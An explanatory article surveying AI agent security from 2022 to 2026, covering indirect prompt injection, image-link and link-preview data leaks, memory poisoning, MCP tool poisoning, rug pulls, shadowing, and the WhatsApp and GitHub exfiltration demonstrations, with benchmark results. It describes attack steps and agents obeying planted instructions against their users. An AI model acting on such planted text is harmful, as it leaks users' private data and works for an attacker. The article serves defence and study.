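# The security of AI agents that run across user devices, the cloud and outside tools

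## How an agent is divided between device, cloud and tools

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions the model chooses, feeds the results back to it, and repeats until the task is finished. People use agents to search their mail, edit files, book travel and run commands, usually through their own accounts. A typical agent in 2026 combines a program on the user's phone or laptop, a model in a company's data centre, and mailboxes, calendars and other services that third parties operate. Its security depends on what data passes between these parts and who else can add to that data.

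Research on agent security is recent. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 247 papers: 3 from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026.

### The parts of an agent

The model only takes in text and images, which form its *context*, and produces text. To use a tool, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the exchange in its developer documentation, *How tool use works*. An application sends the user's message to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the operation and sends back the result along with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of a tool call.

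The *client* is the program that drives this loop. It often runs on the user's device, where it holds credentials and executes tool calls. Some tools run elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the client receives anything.

*Tools* either fetch information or change something, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval and execution. Either the agent's developer or a stranger may write them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and call tools on separate servers. A *connector* is a standing link to an account such as mail or file storage. *Memory* holds notes and past conversations that the client can put back into the context later. *Stored credentials* are the tokens and keys that make a service accept a request as the user's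 own, and the model doesn't need to see them.

### Four layouts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ordinarily pairs a local client with a cloud model. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the client runs on the user's machine and sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. It also keeps session transcripts on the local disk, in plain text, for 30 days by default. Files stay on the machine until the agent reads them. According to *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026), when the agent lists the user's emails, they are added to its context, and the next request carries them to the data centre. Because such an agent works in short steps and inspects every result, private content leaves the device more or less continuously.

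The loop can also run in the cloud, with connectors that reach back to the user's accounts and devices. The web version of Claude Code works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. A proxy handles the login to GitHub, the code-hosting service, so the user's GitHub credentials never enter that machine. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud and devices, shows that where the loop runs has little effect on what the agent can reach. Its developers moved a complete agent between a small device running router software and a cloud container. From either place, the agent read and wrote data on a computer and sent commands to a phone, and it completed all 16 test tasks correctly. However, when the loop runs in the cloud, the user's devices must accept commands from outside.

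Apple's phones use a mixed layout, in which a small local model handles the requests it can and a large cloud model takes the harder ones. The simplest version sends each whole request to one model or the other, but researchers have also tried splitting a single task between them. In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) have the cloud model plan with labelled placeholders in place of private details. For example, it can plan to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device then fills in the figures and does the subtraction. The weakness is that any private detail the local model misses goes to the cloud unmasked. Radovič and colleagues instead had the cloud model write a whole program for the device to run, with a small local model answering narrow questions about the data. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the local model's help raised success from 45.8% to 60.7%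 with one of the cloud models they tried. A cloud loop that read all the data reached 81.0%, about 20 points higher than the approach that kept the data on the device.

A wholly local agent sends nothing to a model provider. However, small models are still poor at running the agent loop. Radovič and colleagues found that none below five billion parameters solved more than 5.9% of AppWorld's standard tasks. A 12-billion-parameter model solved 73%, but its weights alone take up about 6 gigabytes, which they consider too much for phones and similar devices. Running locally also doesn't stop strangers from reaching the agent, since one that handles mail still reads whatever people send to the address.

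### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a user asks an agent with a local client and a cloud model to find an invoice in their email and add its due date to their calendar.

| Hop | What passes | Where it runs | Who else can write to it | Authority in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The user's sentence | Client on the laptop | Nobody, unless the user pastes in outside text | The user's own |
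| 2. First call to the model | The sentence, tool descriptions, saved memory | Model provider's data centre | Authors of the tools; anyone whose text ended up in memory | The user's account with the provider |
| 3. Mail search | A tool call with search terms | Client, then the mail service | Anyone who knows the user's address | A token that can read the mailbox |
| 4. Second call to the model | The messages found | Model provider's data centre | The senders of those messages | The provider account, which now receives private mail |
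| 5. Calendar entry | A tool call with a title and a date | Client, then the calendar service | Indirectly, the senders at hop 4 | A token that can change the calendar |
| 6. Reply | A confirmation; a transcript for the disk | Client on the laptop | Other programs with access to the user's files | The user's own |

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. The fourth column gives a rough map of the ways in. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parts that should not trust each other equally, and each of hops 2 to 5 crosses at least one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts seven such boundaries, including those crossed when outside content enters the context, when stored memory enters a new session, and when a developer installs a tool from a public registry.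 Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, emphasize the step from the model's output to its execution. They regard the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before anything runs.

The line between device and cloud also matters for trust. Yuan and colleagues criticize earlier split designs for treating it as a way to divide computing work and overlooking trust. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) adds that an attack that succeeds at one point in a chain of models across device and cloud can spread to the models further along.

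The agent in the invoice example is most vulnerable at hop 4. Someone might send a false invoice with a wrong date, and the agent would enter it as written. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, and it requires no instructions to the agent. A message might also contain instructions to do something else, such as forward other mail. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions placed in content it reads as if its user had given them. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker gets the instructions into the agent's own input by typing them or slipping them into text the user enters.

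The damage depends largely on what the agent's tokens allow it to do. The task requires only reading one message and creating one calendar entry. A token that can also send and delete mail violates *least privilege*, the rule that a component should hold only the authority its task requires. If the token did not allow sending, the agent could not use it to forward the mail, even if the invoice contained instructions to do so.

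Hardware can protect other hops. A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated area designed to keep data hidden from the machine's own operator, and *attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, uses both in its cloud version. A service releases the agent's keys only after attestation shows that the software matches an expected measurement. When a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. *AgenTEE* (2026) runs the agent in an isolated environment on the user's own device. It assumes that the makers of the model, the agent and the outside services distrust one another, and that none of them trusts the device's ordinary operating system with its secrets.

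These measures guard against a prying operator or a tampered machine, but not against a malicious invoice, which an attested machine will process like any other.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An AI agent may follow instructions in a document it was asked to read, such as an invoice, because language models have no clear boundary between data and commands. Ling and colleagues observe that developers of conventional software often know where data checking ends and privileged execution begins. Web browsers isolate sites from one another for similar reasons. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a defence for browser agents, says language models lack such a boundary because instructions and outside content both become tokens, the small units of text that a model handles, and the model processes them together. Developers can mark where each piece of text came from and train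 the model to prioritise the user's words, but this protection depends on the model interpreting those marks correctly.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same fault as a wrong ordering of trust. An agent should trust its developer most, then the business operating it, then the user, and its surroundings least. Chu argues that most implementations in effect treat text from the surroundings as highly trusted. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and finds it behind every surveyed attack on tool use.

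Security engineers call an agent misled in this way a *confused deputy*, which is a program with authority that is misled into using it for someone else. The sender of the invoice cannot open the user's mailbox or change the calendar, but the agent can do both, and the services accept its requests because its tokens are genuine. The attacker therefore does not need a password or a way to break encryption.

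A chatbot without tools is open to the same confusion, but the consequences are much smaller because it has no delegated authority. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

Persistent state makes this worse, because if the agent saves part of a hostile message to memory, the text can resurface weeks later during unrelated work. Chu points out that this is hard to catch because the first session contains what looks like a normal write to memory, the later one contains what looks like a normal read, and neither holds evidence of both events.

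An agent also works in an environment that other people can alter. Kim and colleagues describe a simple chatbot as having only one path for an attack, from the user's input to the model's output. Each web page, document, tool or shared memory that an agent can use adds another path. Developers cannot simply remove these additions, because they make the agent useful.

### How researchers divide the attack surface

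Ling and colleagues divide an agent's loop into incoming content, planning, decision, tool execution, memory, output and coordination with people or other agents. They look for the transitions where untrusted text turns into action. In this scheme, a hostile invoice enters as content, distorts the plan and does its harm at tool execution. Of the 247 papers they reviewed, 142 deal with prompt injection and only 24 with memory poisoning. They caution against reading these counts as a ranking of danger, especially as 169 of the papers are preprints.

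Chu divides the system into seven layers, each with its own trust boundary: the trained model, its reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the supply of outside software, and governance. A second axis sorts attacks by how long they take to have an effect. Some act immediately, some later in the same session, and some across sessions. At the far end are attacks hidden in the model's weights and harmful drift with no clear starting point. Of 144 placements of papers on this grid, only 9 concern the slower attacks on the top three layers, though Chu judges those the most severe. One person did the sorting, so the small counts are approximate. Chu also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the layers share no data and that the defence looks at only one of them, so the conclusion follows almost directly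 from the assumptions. It is still a sound warning against relying on a single filter.

OWASP, an open-source security community, published a list for practitioners in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and organisations by the count in OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the ten risks, most of them with an incident attached:

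- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privilege
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust
- rogue agents

The categories overlap. An invoice that made the agent forward private mail would count as goal hijacking and probably also as tool misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of recorded failures, matched all 451 incidents within the list's scope to at least one category. The list therefore works as an index, which is how the registry uses it, but it does not measure how likely or serious each risk is.

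None of these schemes sorts risks by where each part of the agent runs. On the OWASP list, a stolen mail token counts as identity and privilege abuse whether it came from a laptop or a vendor's server. But stealing the token from the laptop gives the thief one user's mail, while a breach of the server may expose the tokens of every customer who connected an account.

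## 2022 to 2024: the first connected assistants and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, when most applications built on language models could only produce text. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage that contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the request warned that the passage might contain tricks. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name a day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

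Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In both, a program joins a stranger's text to its own instructions and passes on the result as one string. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Willison hoped that model makers would offer something similar, but one OpenAI model that already took instructions and input separately was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he considered a true separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing language models.

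Early attacks mostly caused embarrassment. A recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The harm was limited because the attackers themselves received the replies, and the bot had no access to anyone's mail or files.

### Instructions planted in web pages

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it, such as a web page, a code library or an email, and needs no access to the model or the victim's account.

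The researchers ran their main test on a real product with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer, so that no other user could find them. In one session, a researcher posed as a journalist. Bing Chat asked about the researcher's work and, once it had a name, urged the researcher to follow a link whose address contained that name. The hidden instructions had set the goal but had not suggested any topics or methods of persuasion.

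Other pages led Bing Chat to give false summaries, leave out *The New York Times* as a source, and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known trick for evading its rules, but it followed similar text in a web page. Its filters apparently checked users' messages but not the pages it read.

Results were weaker on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. A comment in an imported package could steer the suggestions but was much less effective inside larger programs.

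The most alarming demonstrations ran only on mock applications that Greshake and colleagues had built, mostly around GPT-4. In one, an email made the assistant forward the same malicious message to everyone in the address book. In another, the assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server. In a third, it saved the attacker's instructions to its memory and followed them again after a restart. These tests show that the model would misuse such tools if it had them, but not that any product of the time allowed it. The researchers gave no success rates, but said the first drafts of their attacks often worked. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins because they lacked access. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft.

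### Plugins and displayed images

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) describes them as tools that let the model fetch current information, run computations and use outside services. Until then, a planted instruction could mislead the user, but the user still had to click or type something before any harm followed. With plugins, the model's output could directly trigger an action in the user's account.

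Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, first noticed this with a travel plugin. A web page that ChatGPT was reading caused it to start a flight search the user had not requested. In May 2023 Rehberger demonstrated a more serious version. ChatGPT read a malicious page through one plugin, used a second plugin, from the automation company Zapier, to fetch the user's latest email, and sent a summary to the attacker through the first. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working example he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins.

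The attack did not require either plugin to malfunction. Rehberger called this a confused deputy problem in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. Zapier responded by requiring a confirmation from the logged-in user. A confirmation link would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it. The fix protected Zapier's users, but other plugin developers had to add their own checks. *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* found that OpenAI placed only modest restrictions on outside plugins and reviewed them through a weak process.

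An attacker could also get data out without any plugin, because chat programs displayed images from the web. To load an image, a browser or app contacts its web address, which can carry extra text. If planted instructions made the model write an image link with private text in the address, the user's device sent that text to the attacker's server. An ordinary link could send the same data, but only if the user clicked it. Willison (2023) drew attention to an early version of this attack by Roman Samoilenko, who used an image one pixel wide.

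Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* recounts that an attacker needed only a comment or advertisement on a page to steal other text from it. By 15 June Microsoft had limited the images that Bing Chat could load to a few trusted addresses. OpenAI received a similar report on 9 April. According to Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI at first replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

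In December 2023 OpenAI added a partial fix: the web version of ChatGPT checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before showing the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* points out that small amounts of text could still leak, and that because the check ran in the client, each client had to implement it separately. The iPhone app didn't have the check, so the same model could be safer to use in a browser than in that app.

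### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a memory feature in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September (The Hacker News, *Spyware via Memory Function*, 2024). The feature let ChatGPT save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Rehberger found that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories, much as Greshake and colleagues had shown with their mock application. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report in May 2024, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw.

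In June Rehberger submitted a demonstration that combined false memories with the image leak. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the user asked ChatGPT to look at a malicious page, and the page led it to save instructions as a memory. ChatGPT then followed them in every new conversation, and its Mac app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server.

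The leak depended on the Mac app, which OpenAI had released without the image check that it had added to the web version months earlier. TechSpot reported that the attack did not work on the website. The instructions stayed in memory between conversations, and the app provided a way to send data out.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, released in September 2024. The fix stopped attackers from using images to send data out of the app, but they could still plant memories through web pages and documents. Embrace The Red advised users to check their saved memories regularly and delete suspicious ones. Planted memories later mattered more in always-on agents, which keep memories and act without a user watching.

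### Recall and data kept on the device

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. It took a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and made it searchable. All of this happened on the computer, which Microsoft presented as a privacy advantage. The dispute about Recall concerned who else could read a detailed record of a person's activity once software had stored it on their machine. Recall was not an agent, and the dispute did not involve prompt injection.

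The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Recall running before its release. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he agreed that the processing was local but found that Recall stored the extracted text in a plain-text database in the user's folder. Disk encryption would protect the database from someone who stole the laptop, but not from malware, because Windows decrypts files for programs that run while the user is logged in. Beaumont tried an ordinary data-stealing program on a machine with Microsoft's security software. The software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the program had already taken the Recall data. Several days of activity took up only about 90 kilobytes. Deleted messages also stayed in the database.

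Microsoft said that even a computer's administrators could not view another user's snapshots, but Beaumont reported opening the database from a second account on the same machine. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted the contents automatically, and told reporters that the database was unencrypted, according to Security Affairs.

Before the public release, Microsoft turned Recall off by default, encrypted the search index and required users to prove their presence through Windows Hello, its sign-in system (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). On 13 June it postponed the general preview and said that volunteer testers would get Recall first. It made larger changes in September. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes encrypted snapshots whose keys stay inside an isolated part of the computer's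 memory. Access expires after a while, and users can remove Recall altogether.

The redesigned Recall came out in April 2025, but the argument continued. In 2026 Hagenah showed that malware could wait for the user to unlock Recall and then take data from the program that displays it. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah considered the encryption itself sound. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April 2026, saying the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. But in 2024 Microsoft had said that the expiry of access would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's login, and Hagenah's tool did something very close to that. Recall's data is much better protected than in the first version, but a program running under the user's account can still reach it once it is on screen.

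### What AgentDojo measured

Most of the evidence up to this point came from individual demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment to measure how often attacks succeed. It simulates office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, with dummy data and more than 70 tools. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, such as sending money to the attacker, which gave 629 security tests. They placed the attacker's text in content the agent would read while working, such as emails and web pages.

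Ordinary software then checked whether the user's task had succeeded and whether the attacker's goal had been met. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might mislead it too. They also counted how many tasks an agent completed with no attack present, because an agent could achieve a low attack success rate by doing nothing.

The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report in their introduction that attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents, but their closer tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o found a rate of about 46% to 48%. That rate fell to about 23% when the attack addressed the model or user by the wrong name. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, 92% of attacks succeeded. One attack in the travel setting never succeeded,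 as it required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out personal details. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

The best defence in these tests was a form of least privilege: the model chose its tools before reading any outside content. This lowered attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the user's task already required the tools the attacker needed, or when the agent could not plan its tool use in advance. A separate detector also blocked many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer ordinary tasks.

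These figures come from models that are now long out of date. The attacks were simple and did not adapt to each defence, so 7.5% was not an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. AgentDojo is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied the benchmark to 13 models from six providers.

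### Expectations in late 2024

Vendors' decisions suggest that many developers considered such attacks a low risk in 2024, though no survey recorded their views. OpenAI initially declined to fix the image leak and did not accept false memories as a security flaw. Google rated a similar leak in its Vertex AI service as high impact but low likelihood, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, although it fixed the leak in 2023. This view had some basis, because apart from pranks such as those on the Twitter bot, the attacks described above were researchers' demonstrations, and most required the victim to open a particular page or document.

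Some also hoped that better training and filters would solve the problem. By mid-2024 researchers had proposed training models to rank instructions, marking outside text, and scanning it for attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues judged none of these methods foolproof and expected that stopping stronger attacks would take a major advance in models' ability to tell instructions from data.

Others had doubted from the start that a reliable fix was near. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues argued that a simple filter might miss disguised instructions, while a filter model able to understand them might also follow them. Rehberger warned in *37C3 New Important Instructions* that there might never be a deterministic solution.

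Companies kept releasing products with the image leak, which gave the doubters some support. When GitHub fixed the flaw in Copilot Chat in June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed five earlier cases, including products from Google and Amazon. That December the security company Tenable reported a way around OpenAI's image check, and Tenable (2025) stated that OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix. In January 2025 Aim Labs reported what Willison (2025) called an extended variant of the leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test two years earlier.

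## Spring 2025: shared tool protocols and malicious tools

OpenAI built its 2023 plugins for ChatGPT, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, let developers write a tool once and offer it to any client that supported the protocol. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes tens of thousands of MCP servers appearing in less than a year. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). One agent could now use tools from several unconnected developers, and users had little way to check those tools.

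### How a tool reaches the model

In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools. A local server runs on the user's own computer, usually from a package the user has installed, and a remote server runs on someone else's machines. A task goes through six steps, most of which take something on trust:

1. The user adds servers to the client. The user trusts whoever published them and, for a local server, also trusts its code with any files and passwords it can reach.
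2. The client asks each server for its tools. The server sends back a name for each one, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments it needs. The client assumes that the descriptions are honest and still match what the user approved.
3. The client puts the descriptions from all the servers into the model's context. It relies on the model to apply each description only to the tool it belongs to.
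4. The model chooses a tool and writes the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official documentation, calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason.
5. The client may ask the user to confirm the call before sending it to the server. The user assumes that the dialog shows everything important.
6. The server carries out the operation and the client adds the result to the context. The model should treat the result as data, but it may follow instructions in it.

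The attacks that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 entered at step 6, through content the agent had fetched. Attackers could now get in earlier, at steps 2 and 3, because the model reads every tool description before it opens any email or web page.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which introduced the term *tool poisoning* for instructions hidden in a tool's description. Clients gave the model the full description but often showed the user a simplified version. Invariant tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The agent read the user's private login keys and a file of credentials for other servers, then sent them to the malicious server in one of the tool's arguments. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call,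 but its dialog did not show the keys.

Invariant also described the *rug pull*, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. This is easier with a remote server. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update. The user can then check what has changed, though few do.

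In *shadowing*, a description from one server changes how the agent uses a tool from another. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with a fake calculator. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and did not mention the change in its replies.

A malicious description can also stay inactive at first. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that takes effect only when a chosen phrase comes up in conversation. The attacker then receives everything said so far. A user who tests the tool for a few minutes might see nothing wrong.

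Invariant recommended that clients show users the full descriptions, limit the flow of data between servers, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each description to detect changes. A fingerprint would stop a rug pull but would not help if the description was malicious when the user first approved it.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. An agent in Cursor was connected to two servers. One was a WhatsApp server that the user trusted, with tools for reading chats and sending messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact.

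The attacker's server first sent a harmless description, which the user approved. The next time the server started, it sent a different description containing instructions about WhatsApp messages. The client did not tell the user about the change. When the user later asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number, along with the chat history already in its context.

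The random-fact tool's description alone was enough for the attack to work. The agent did not need to call the tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server, so isolating the attacker's program from the rest of the computer would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent was reading and sending messages as the user.

Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the dialog showed a phone number where the user might have expected a contact's name. The message looked like a short greeting, and the prompt offered little protection because the stolen text was hidden unless the user scrolled right.

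Two days later Invariant added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, and Invariant found it slightly harder to carry out than the earlier attack, possibly because model makers had trained their models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

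Invariant did not report how often either version worked. The company sold security software for agents and promoted it in its posts. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible on popular clients, but they are little evidence of how common or reliable the attacks would be.

### How often poisoned descriptions worked

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox to measure tool poisoning on a larger scale. They took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The agent saw the descriptions of both the poisoned tool and the genuine tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to do the harm, as happened in the WhatsApp demonstration.

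Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. More capable models were often more vulnerable. The researchers think this is because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. For one small Qwen3 model, turning on reasoning raised the rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

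Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent do something unrelated succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on how they began. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small change is harder for the model to detect because the agent is still doing roughly what the user wanted.

Models almost never recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. The researchers did not count this as a success, so the attacker had influenced more models than the headline figure indicates.

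The study may overstate the risk because it recorded the calls that models proposed, some of which a user or client might have stopped. It may also understate the risk because it did not tailor its attacks to particular defences, as a determined attacker would. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the agents of late 2026.

### From private to public repositories on GitHub

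In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that an agent could leak private data even when none of its tools were malicious. The demonstration connected Claude Opus 4, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, to GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant set up an account with a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and Invariant posted one containing instructions.

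The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose to allow all calls and stop checking.

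The agent had access to private data, read content from strangers and could send information out, a combination Willison called the *lethal trifecta*. The GitHub server provided all three by itself. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious description came from a second server, so a user could have avoided that version of the attack by not installing that server. The GitHub attack required only one well-known server and a public repository.

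Invariant stressed that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. The agent's token covered both kinds of repository, and GitHub could not tell that a stranger's text had prompted the agent's requests. Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak but would also prevent legitimate work that involves two repositories.

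In August 2025, GitHub announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets (GitHub, 2025). Such a scan can catch a leaked access token because it has a recognisable form. Private details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad are harder to detect because they look like any other text.

### Flawed programs and malicious code

Some security problems with MCP were conventional programming errors that didn't involve misleading the model. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote servers. When mcp-remote connected to a malicious server, the server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. The developers fixed the flaw with an update.

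Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reported a flaw in a Slack server that Anthropic had written but no longer maintained. Slack fetches a preview of any web link in a message. An agent misled by a document could post a link whose address contained private data, and Slack would send that data to an outside server when it fetched the preview. This was a new form of the image leak from 2023. The attack began with prompt injection, but developers could block this leak by turning off link previews in the server's code.

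Other tools are malicious by design. In September 2025, Koi Security reported a backdoor in postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service. The package had worked normally for 15 versions before its author added code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The model called the tool correctly and gave the right recipient, so neither a better-trained model nor a check of the tool's description would have caught the theft.

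*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied whether scanners could detect malicious code of this kind. The code runs on the user's device with the agent's access to files, which often include saved memories and credentials. The researchers had coding models write 1,300 small malicious tools, covering 13 kinds of harm such as stealing credentials, deleting files and slowing down the agent, and checked in a controlled environment that each one worked. Commercial models produced them for one to four US cents each, despite their safety training. The researchers also added malicious code to 5,727 real tools and kept another 4,846 real tools unchanged to test for false alarms.

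VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners, raised no false alarms but missed nearly all the malicious tools. Scanners designed for agent tools found more, though several flagged a third or more of the harmless code. If a user rejected every tool that at least one of the six scanners flagged, about 26% of the small malicious tools and 8% of the altered real ones would still get through. The user would also reject about two-thirds of the harmless repositories.

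The combined scanners were correct 81% of the time, but labelling everything malicious would have been correct about 86% of the time, because most of the test material was malicious. Malicious tools are probably much rarer in real collections, so most warnings there would be false. The harmless set may have contained a few malicious tools, but Hu and colleagues examined 200 flagged tools from it by hand and found none that were malicious. Public collections are too large for anyone to review by hand. One directory of MCP servers listed more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch. A newer marketplace for skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code, listed over 934,000 within months.

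### When the agent hands over its context

Malicious code on the user's device can read files, but it normally has access only to the parts of the current conversation that the model puts in the tool call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool's name and description could lead the model to include the rest. The descriptions contained no obvious commands and read like those of ordinary tools.

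The researchers tested the tools on 200 simulated users, with an agent running a small Qwen3 model. The agent chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. After choosing it, the agent usually copied the request almost word for word. It copied conversation histories less exactly, though their length made little difference. It disclosed about 65% of the names of installed tools on average.

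The attack also worked on models that the researchers had not used to develop it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the agent chose the malicious tool in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the target. The rate was much lower in a real product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests with 20 tools available each time. When it did, it passed on most of the targeted information. This result is probably the best guide to the risk at the time, but it covers one product and one model, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The test also assumed that the user had already installed the malicious tool.

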